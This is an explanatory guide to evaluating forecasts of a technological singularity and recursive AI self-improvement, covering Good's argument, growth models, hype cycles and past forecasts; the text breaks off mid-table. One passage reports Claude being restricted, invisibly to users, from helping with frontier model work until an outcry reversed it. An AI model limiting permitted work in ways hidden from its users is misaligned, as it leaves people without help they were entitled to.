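# How to Judge Forecasts of a Technological Singularity and Self-Improving AI

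## What do "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement" mean?

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that human history as we know it ends, or at least that nobody can foresee what comes next. Most versions of the prediction rely on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. RSI might lead to an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. People often use the three terms interchangeably, but *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and RSI as the mechanism.

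For decades this was all speculation about machines nobody knew how to build. By 2026 AI systems were doing part of AI research. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of rapid automation. Some observers see such uses of AI as the start of a runaway process. Others see them as closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

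### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, put forward the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only a few sentences:

1. Premise: an ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far outdoes even the cleverest human being at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Premise: designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
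3. First conclusion: an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Second conclusion: there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first conclusion is fairly safe. If people managed to build the machine, a better designer ought to manage a better one. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good implicitly assumed the process repeats, with each machine designing the next. The gains also have to hold up from one round to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers made this second assumption explicit as the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design future AI systems (as summarized by the computer scientist Roman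 Yampolskiy (2015) in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

Good also judged it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces the passage. That forecast failed, but Good's argument does not depend on it, because the argument concerns only what would follow from such a machine.

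### What Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil added

The word "singularity" was in use before Good wrote. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled that in the 1950s John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology that seemed to approach a singularity, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to Good's idea. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, and described the singularity as the point at which people would have to discard their models of the future. He described four possible routes to it: intelligent computers, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the human mind. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

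The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to establish the term RSI, which he used for improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he complained that people were blending three schools of thought. The "accelerating change" school holds that technology follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when future inventions will arrive. The "event horizon" school holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do, and the "intelligence explosion" school holds Good's view. The strong forms of these views conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curves to 2099 cannot also hold that the world after superhuman AI is unpredictable.

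In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's thesis into a question about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. That was enough to double the neutron level every two minutes. If the average had been below 1, the level would have flattened out.

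The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) helped bring the idea to the general public. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes the singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil attributes this change to a general law under which technology as a whole improves exponentially, and he expects it to result in people merging with their machines. On a question-and-answer page for the book, he set the date at 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs his reasoning, traces that date largely to trends in computer hardware.

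### The parts of a singularity hypothesis

These writers disagree about what is growing, how fast it grows and what happens at the end. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), therefore uses a general definition from *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012). Under this definition, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity and predicts that its growth will accelerate and lead to a break in human history.

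Good writes about growth in the general intelligence of machines, while Kurzweil writes about growth in the power of technology as a whole. Evidence about one may have little bearing on the other. Computer chips, for example, improved for decades without any machine designing its own successor. Predictions also differ in the size of the break they describe. Thorstad cites a proposal that machines should reach 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence, and Chalmers's picture of a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. There is no agreed scale for measuring either. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion, and criticizes the assumptions about growth.

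The term "accelerated growth" is also imprecise. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so the doubling time stays constant. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and double in the first year.

| | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
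|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling (1 to 2) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling (2 to 4) | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third doubling (4 to 8) | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth doubling (8 to 16) | 96 months | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| Total time to reach 1,000 | 999 years | about 10 years | just under 24 months |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | at 24 months |

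The last column reaches infinity because its doubling times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to only 24 months, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into two years. Mathematicians call the date when a quantity becomes infinite a singularity. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which this date comes 18 months after the start. Intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and has grown by a factor of 1,000 by month 17.9. Kurzweil's growth rates, by contrast, stay finite and only look vertical to people living through them. Ord shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity.

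Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A hyperbolic model may describe part of a trajectory well, then fail when some limit takes hold before the critical date. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, and their model implied an infinite number of people by 2026. The curve matched past data, but population growth later slowed, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the total will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

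### Six levels of claim

Claims about self-improving AI vary greatly in strength. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest and gives an example of how evidence for each can fall short of supporting the next.

| Level | What it asserts | Why it does not establish the next level |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps researchers | AI does part of the work under human direction | An AI may write 80% of a company's code while people still choose every research question. |
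| AI leads most research work | AI plans and carries out more than half of the work, and people supervise | An AI may run 90 projects out of 100 unaided while the other ten, which only people can do, hold up the rest. |
| Full automation | AI can do all of the research without human researchers | A fully automated laboratory may slow down each year because each discovery takes more work than the one before. |
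| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing | If the pace of progress rises by 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double. |
| Intelligence explosion | Years of AI progress happen in months or less | An AI may gain a decade's worth of skill at programming in six months while drug trials still take years. |
| Singularity | Human history breaks off, or nobody can foresee its course | This is the highest level, and it requires evidence about society as well as about AI. |

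The term RSI causes confusion because writers set different thresholds for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Ord applies it whenever AI contributes to building AI, even if people do almost all of the work or the gains soon stop. Yampolskiy requires that a system become better at improving itself. A program that speeds up other programs would not qualify just because someone applied it to its own code, because it might become 20% faster on the first pass, 3% faster on the second, and no faster after a few more. The claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore true in Ord's sense but false in Anthropic's.

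None of these definitions requires a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the loop as a research arrangement that can include AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The loop is recursive when the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that this is happening.

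Good skipped the step from automation to acceleration, which remains the most contested. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even a machine that improves its own ability to improve might stall after a few generations. The levels also need not be reached in order. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration depends on how strongly better AI feeds back into faster research, and that feedback could in principle become strong enough to cause acceleration while people still do some of the work.

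"Intelligence explosion" also has two meanings. Chan and colleagues use it as above, to mean years of advances in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for the much stronger condition that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. They do so because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take years. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* adds two slower versions, one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs both that and AI-driven improvements in chip production. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion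 but were probably approaching it.

### Uplift and acceleration

Much of the evidence from AI companies concerns uplift, which is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than without it. Uplift can differ greatly from acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier baseline period.

Suppose that writing code takes up half of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the project needs 55% of its former time, and the team's uplift is about 1.8. If the easy discoveries are gone and the next advance takes 1.8 times as much work as the last one, the team still makes advances at its old pace. Its acceleration is then 1, meaning no speedup, despite the uplift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation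 may just be the next step needed to maintain the current rate of progress. For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects.

Forecasters can ask about acceleration directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasting experts estimated the chance that as much progress as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024 would soon take only two. Even in scenarios where automation has advanced far enough for AI to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the experts put the chance of this threefold acceleration at only 18%.

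### When a forecast is substantiated

A question like that becomes testable once it has a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for judging the forecast right or wrong. "Six years of progress in two" still needs an agreed measure of progress. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, gave a more typical forecast to the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune sees around a 10% chance that self-improving AI will exist in two years and a 50% chance that it will within five. The dates and probabilities are clear, but the article gives no rule for deciding whether a particular system counts as self-improving AI. Because Ord's and Anthropic's definitions differ so much, two honest judges could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

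Forecasters also need a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted thing happened, as a starting point before they look at the details of the present case. The hard part is choosing which cases to compare. One could count earlier predictions of thinking machines. Vinge acknowledged a complaint that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave explicit dates in response. Or one could count technologies that helped to improve themselves, such as computer chips, which power the tools used to design better chips. That loop has run for decades without an explosion. A forecaster may still have a good reason to depart from the base rate. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might take over an ever larger share of the research itself, which chips never did.

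A substantiated forecast has a defined outcome, a date and a probability, a stated mechanism, and evidence relevant to the level of claim it makes. Good's forecast had a date, a rough probability and a mechanism, but little evidence that each round of improvement would make the next possible. The same requirements apply to predictions that machines will never accelerate their own progress. A forecast that fails these requirements may still be true, just as a guess about a coin toss is right half the time.

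## How do claims that the singularity is near arise and spread?

Most people meet a forecast of the singularity second-hand, in a headline or a post that retells something else. By then its definitions, dates and conditions have often dropped out. What remains is a circulating narrative, a claim that people repeat without its original evidence or caveats. It typically forms in five steps:

1. Someone at or near an AI company observes something, hears a rumour or issues a statement. A model may, for example, pass a mathematics test that earlier models failed.
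2. A small community that already expects a singularity reads the news as a sign of it.
3. Other people repeat this reading and leave out the uncertainties.
4. Journalists, investors and politicians pick it up, because it gives them a story to print, a company to fund or a law to propose.
5. Their interest then serves as evidence. "Everyone" now seems to expect the event, although many of them rely on the same original statement.

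The fifth step makes people think there is more evidence than there is. When ten reporters rewrite one company's blog post, a reader has one piece of evidence, not the ten they would have if each reporter had investigated a different laboratory and reached the same conclusion.

### From mailing lists to X

In the 1990s the second step took place mostly on mailing lists. The Extropians, who hoped that technology would remove every limit on human life, including death, started theirs in 1991. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson posted to it. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to create a self-improving AI and later to make one safe. In 2001 he started another list, SL4, named after "shock level 4", the highest level on a scale of how startling ideas about the future are. SL4 was for people who were no longer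 shocked by the singularity, so anyone who found the premise absurd had little reason to join.

The institute also presented the idea to scientists and investors at the Singularity Summits it held from 2006 to 2012. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 summit. Thiel already funded the institute, and he became one of DeepMind's first backers. The institute has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

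LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky launched in 2009, encourages its members to attach probabilities to their beliefs. This makes their forecasts easier to check, though people who read the same essays may still make the same mistakes. The far larger r/singularity forum on Reddit has millions of members, who share benchmark charts, product news and screenshots of X posts by AI company staff.

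### Three episodes

A single post on X can start speculation that the singularity is near. On January 4, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He added that it might be about the idea that we live in a simulation or the difficulty of knowing when AI progress takes off. Speculation about secret breakthroughs grew over the next two weeks. On January 20, Altman complained that "twitter hype is out of control again" and told readers to cut their expectations a hundredfold. He wrote that OpenAI had not built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

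The Q* rumour began with a leak. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. On November 22 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that several researchers had earlier written to the board to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough towards AGI. Its model reportedly solved mathematics problems only at the level of schoolchildren, but this made researchers optimistic about what it would do later. Reuters said it had not seen the letter and could not verify the model's abilities.

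Others supplied the missing details. An anonymous document on the forum 4chan claimed that OpenAI's system had broken a standard form of encryption, but nobody ever authenticated it. A source told The Verge that the board had never received the letter. In March 2024 a law firm's review for OpenAI found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused Altman's dismissal, so the rumour was apparently wrong about why he lost his job. But it was right that Q* existed. Reuters later identified Q* as the forerunner of "Strawberry", the project behind the o1 reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

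The third episode began with an official announcement on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and called it the first "that was instrumental in creating itself". Futurism's *Creation Myth* pointed out that, in practice, this meant the team had used early versions for jobs such as debugging the model's training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes another passage, in which OpenAI credits research projects "spanning months or years across all of OpenAI".

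Days later Matt Shumer, who runs an AI software company, published *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay for friends and family outside the industry. Shumer quoted OpenAI's sentence, concluded that the AI had helped build itself, and compared the moment to February 2020, when few people yet took Covid seriously. The essay drew tens of millions of views on X. Shumer's description of Codex was accurate at the lowest of the six levels of claim, which is that AI helps researchers. The comparison with a pandemic suggests a much higher level, because a virus keeps spreading without engineers.

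### Why promises attract money and allies

Sociologists have studied the same process in other technologies. In *Promising Technology* (1993), Harro van Lente describes how a promise turns into a requirement. To get money and time, engineers say that something can be done. Once funders and rivals accept the promise, the engineers have to deliver and the rivals feel they must respond. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) argues that expectations attract investment, assign roles and give people who have never met a reason to work together.

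Startups can seek large investments on the promise of self-improving AI before anyone can test it. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Richard Socher was raising hundreds of millions of dollars for a self-improving AI startup, in a round that could value it at about $4 billion. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quotes Socher as saying "I can't share too much". Outsiders had little to judge except the promise and the founders' records.

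Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, helps to explain why caveats disappear. The people who built and tested the guidance systems knew the weak points and had doubts. Opponents of the missile programme also had doubts. Confidence was highest among people in between, who were committed to the technology but did not produce the knowledge about it. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

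AI only partly fits the pattern. People who repeat a company's results are often surer of them than the researchers who obtained them. But some of the boldest forecasts come from company leaders, who work close to the research. Their confidence may come from their distance from the experiments and their stake in the outcome, or from results that outsiders have not seen, and we cannot tell which from the certainty trough.

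Another explanation compares the singularity to a religious hope. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In both, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one and people receive new bodies, which in the AI version are machines that house uploaded minds. Geraci also argues that such stories bring prestige and funding to AI research. Altman's remark in July 2026 that "I've been waiting for this my whole life", quoted in ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, fits the comparison.

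A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Hydrogen bombs exist, even though fears of a weapon that could end civilization echo the Book of Revelation. The resemblance may explain why the idea of a singularity appeals to people, which is a good reason to check the evidence more strictly. Sceptics' claims need the same scrutiny, since it is comforting to expect life to go on as usual.

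### How "RSI" became a common term in 2026

Dated documents let us follow the phrase "recursive self-improvement" from specialists to the general press. OpenAI used it in a blog post in December 2025. In January 2026, Axios applied it to models that keep learning after training, which need not involve an AI designing another AI. Academics were adopting the phrase too. According to the newsletter Turing Post, a workshop at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, treated recursive self-improvement as a concrete engineering problem.

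On May 4, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026 and thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas. Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) published an interview in which Clark described a system that, when told to make a better version of itself, "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". Clark himself had dropped the qualifier "could plausibly". The article also noted that "intelligence explosion", a term long used in AI safety circles, now appeared in an official Anthropic document.

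Three announcements followed in early June. OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) on June 3. In the full document, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "We also see early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's ...". It gave no measurements there to support this claim, and wrote that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards RSI.

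On June 4 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which considered three futures: a stall, faster progress with people still setting the direction, and full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic thought the evidence pointed to the second.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced an "RSI Lab" at about the same time. Its *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* lists six projects from 2024 to 2026 as RSI research, including a program that rewrites its own code and a system that writes scientific papers. Yet Sakana's plan treats RSI itself as the third of four phases, a turning point that has not yet come. The Decoder commented that nobody had yet proved that self-improving systems could offset the advantage of large data centres.

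Clark told Axios that the best approach was "to socialize the concept", and that Anthropic wanted lawmakers to know about it early. The idea soon reached foreign-policy analysts, and the Council on Foreign Relations called the essay arguably the most important of several recent developments at Anthropic.

The first day's coverage dropped some of the conditions. Anthropic had written that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reported that AI is moving so fast that "soon it will be able to advance itself without human involvement". The headline of Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* added that the company "urges a global pause on development". Anthropic had called for the option of a pause, and expected to join one if other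 leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan's article mentions that other laboratories would need to agree, but many people who saw the headline will not have read that far.

The DeepLearning.AI newsletter's *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's essay. The article presents OpenAI's sentence about early signs as one of the reactions, although OpenAI had published it a day before the essay. Both this article and Nolan's repeat Anthropic's figure for the growth in code per engineer but omit its warning that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

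Retellings further from the source contain larger errors. gentic.news' AI-generated article *OpenAI Signals Recursive Self-Improvement Is Emerging Now* took OpenAI's sentence from an account on X and reported that the document behind it was not public. It also proposed that a similar acknowledgement from Anthropic or Google DeepMind within 60 days would confirm the trend across the industry. Under that test, two companies' claims could count as confirming each other even if the companies meant different things. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the blogger ana15 misdated Anthropic's supposed call for a pause to June 8 and wondered whether the company had secretly seen RSI work. Some retellings keep the source's caveats, though. Der Spiegel reported that, according to Anthropic, RSI systems did not exist yet.

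By September some writers were using the abbreviation RSI, for recursive self-improvement, without explaining it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had published two pieces about RSI on the same day, one of which never spelled it out, and commented, "I think it's their new AGI".

On September 19 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the prospect of models teaching themselves "appears ever closer to reality". ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) ran the report under a headline that leading labs say this is "near", although the article notes that Anthropic had not said how close it was. The News International's *How close is AI to recursive self-improvement?* (2026), published the same day with a very similar opening, said the phenomenon "is now turning into a reality". Three days later, Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear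 hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) introduced it to general readers as "AI learning to make itself unstoppable".

The term spread without settling on one meaning:

| Source | Date in 2026 | What "recursive self-improvement" meant |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | January | Models that keep learning after training |
| OpenAI | June | AI speeding up the development of AI |
| Anthropic | June | An AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously |
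| Sakana AI | June | AI agents that write, test and verify the code of their own underlying models |
| Scribner | September | An AI model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance |

OpenAI's "early signs" and Anthropic's "not there yet" are therefore compatible.

In November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported in *Fortune* that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that belief in recursion, together with a new report by the evaluation group METR, led influential observers to expect recursive self-improvement sooner. METR's report was new evidence, so repetition does not explain the whole shift. But anyone who treats companies, newspapers and commentators as independent sources may count the same few statements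 many times.

### Incentives on every side

AI companies gain most obviously from claims that the singularity is near. Nolan notes that Anthropic published its June essay a week after filing confidential papers for a stock-market listing, and that some observers suspected it of trying to stir up hype. In November, according to Willison, co-founder Tom Brown told prospective investors that the company's gains in computing efficiency could accelerate "as we approach recursive self-improvement". In June Anthropic had said that recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control of AI. Both statements can be true, but Brown's helps to sell shares. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June essay.

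Outsiders can ask what a company loses by issuing a warning, since they cannot measure its sincerity. In June Anthropic limited Claude's help with building frontier language models in ways that users could not see, saying that models were speeding up their own development. Willison reports that the company backed down after an outcry from researchers. The restriction would have hindered competitors while Anthropic went on using its own models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who wants such work open to everyone, argued that a leading laboratory that favours slowing down should bar itself from using its best model for frontier research.

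Groups that warn about AI need attention and donations, and news outlets need readers. *Fortune* ran the AP report under a headline that began *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) and went on to quote "this physics professor", who calls full autonomy the worst idea in human history. The AP report states that the professor, Anthony Aguirre, also heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. His advocacy doesn't make him wrong, but someone who read only the headline would take him for a neutral scientist.

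Sceptics have interests too. *RSI Is the New AGI* calls the potential for RSI "distant", without giving a date or a probability, and argues against any pause in research. DeepLearning.AI sells AI courses and does better if the field keeps growing. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, dismisses the fear of RSI as panic and defines "doomers" as people worried "past the point of rational fear". This definition assumes that their fear is irrational, which Higgins needs to show. A writer known for calling AI overhyped loses face by conceding that progress has sped up, as does a forecaster whose predicted intelligence explosion fails to come.

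One argument against the marketing explanation is that warnings invite regulation. OpenAI has cited the prospect of AI-accelerated AI development as a reason for mandatory national rules. In its June blueprint, the company asks for government evaluation of the most capable models before release, yearly independent audits and enforceable penalties. A company that only wanted to impress investors could have left these out. Government attention can also hurt a company's business. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The Council does not attribute the order to the essay.

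Companies can still benefit from regulation they ask for. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that slow down its rivals. Anthropic rejects the charge. OpenAI's blueprint would replace state laws on the same risks with federal law, give the evaluators no power to block a release, and let companies release a model without penalty if the evaluators missed their deadline. These terms make the proposal less burdensome for OpenAI than its list of demands suggests, though audits and penalties would still be burdens. A company's request for regulation is therefore good evidence that its forecast isn't pure salesmanship, but weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

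### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast about AI, unlike one about the weather, can change what it predicts, because it reaches the people who build, fund and regulate AI. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to cases like a bank run, in which a rumour that a sound bank will fail makes depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, was partly self-fulfilling, because from the 1990s chip makers and their suppliers wrote the expected pace into joint roadmaps and planned their research to keep up with it.

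Clark's forecast has such an element. He supports it partly by noting that OpenAI and several startups aim to automate AI research, and that one of these startups, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million. He reasons that so much money should produce at least some progress, but the investors provide it partly because they believe forecasts like his. Rivalry can have the same effect, since a company that thinks its competitors are close to RSI has a reason to hurry. OpenAI expects RSI to increase the competitive pressure on companies and nations. Warnings can also speed up AI development. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", partly by helping DeepMind find funding.

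Forecasts are harder to score when they can affect the outcome. Suppose the chance of fully automated AI research by 2028 is 60% if investors expect it and pay for the necessary chips, and 30% if they do not. A forecaster who announces either number and convinces investors will be right about the odds.

Warnings can instead make the predicted event less likely. Suppose the event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody worries, and every 10 points in a published forecast prompt enough caution to lower that chance by 5 points. A forecaster who publishes 60% will be wrong, because the reaction cuts the chance to 30%. The correct number to publish is 40%, which lowers the chance by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954, for election forecasts, that such a number exists as long as people's reactions change gradually with the forecast. For AI, nobody can calculate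 this number because nobody knows how strongly governments and companies would react.

Forecasters can state what their forecasts assume, for example that governments will not agree to a pause. Otherwise, if governments did agree to one and 2028 passed without automated AI research, it would be hard to tell whether the warning had worked or had been a false alarm.

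## How accurate have past forecasts of advanced AI been?

The dates given in some forecasts of runaway growth and human-level AI have now arrived. These forecasts missed in both directions, and the one with the most exact date was about human population growth rather than AI.

### A population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in *Science*. They wrote that population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion.

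The formula is a hyperbola, the curve behind some models of an intelligence explosion, and it relies on a similar feedback loop. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* explains the loop: each generation makes some technological advances, these support a larger next generation, and the larger generation makes more advances. From 24 estimates of past population, the three researchers obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

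where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. With 60 years left the formula gives about 3 billion people, with 30 years left about 6 billion, and with 15 years left about 12 billion.

The formula typically differed from the estimates by only 7%, and the researchers put the margin of error on the date at five and a half years. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years using the evidence of his day. The choice of November 13 was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

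For decades, population data seemed to confirm the forecast. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-up articles, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual mid-year population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
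| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

The growth rate was a much earlier sign that the formula would fail. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* reports that the rate peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1962, two years after the article, and then fell steadily. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Population was still above the formula's prediction in 1987 only because it had earlier grown faster than predicted.

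Growth slowed because people had fewer children. *How Does World Population Grow?* points out that fertility has fallen since the 1960s at about the rate needed to turn exponential growth into roughly linear growth. Technology kept improving, but the feedback loop ended because those improvements no longer led to more births.

Yakovenko checked the curve against data up to 2023. A hyperbola fits well only from about 1700 to 2000, and the best fit now has the population becoming infinite in 2030. Three centuries of good data are still not enough to determine how the growth ends. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, whereas *How Does World Population Grow?* cites demographers who expect the peak around 2100.

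A close fit shows that a feedback loop has been running, but not whether it will continue or when the curve will fail. By mid-2023, the formula implied that population would double in under two years, which would have required every woman and girl alive to have about two children in that time. Anyone extending a similar curve for AI can look for the same kind of limit, such as the time it takes to train a model or build a chip factory. It also helps to watch the growth rate, because the population growth rate began to fall about thirty years before the total fell behind the formula.

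### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to check, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in these dates.

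Armstrong first turned each prediction into a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median. If someone predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, Armstrong did not adjust the date. These rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart.

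Dates 16 to 25 years ahead were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). One explanation is that a date 20 years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence for this weak. They found no support for another popular idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected life.

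Their best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It was based on a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered, the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how the person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible answers. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by occupation:

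| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
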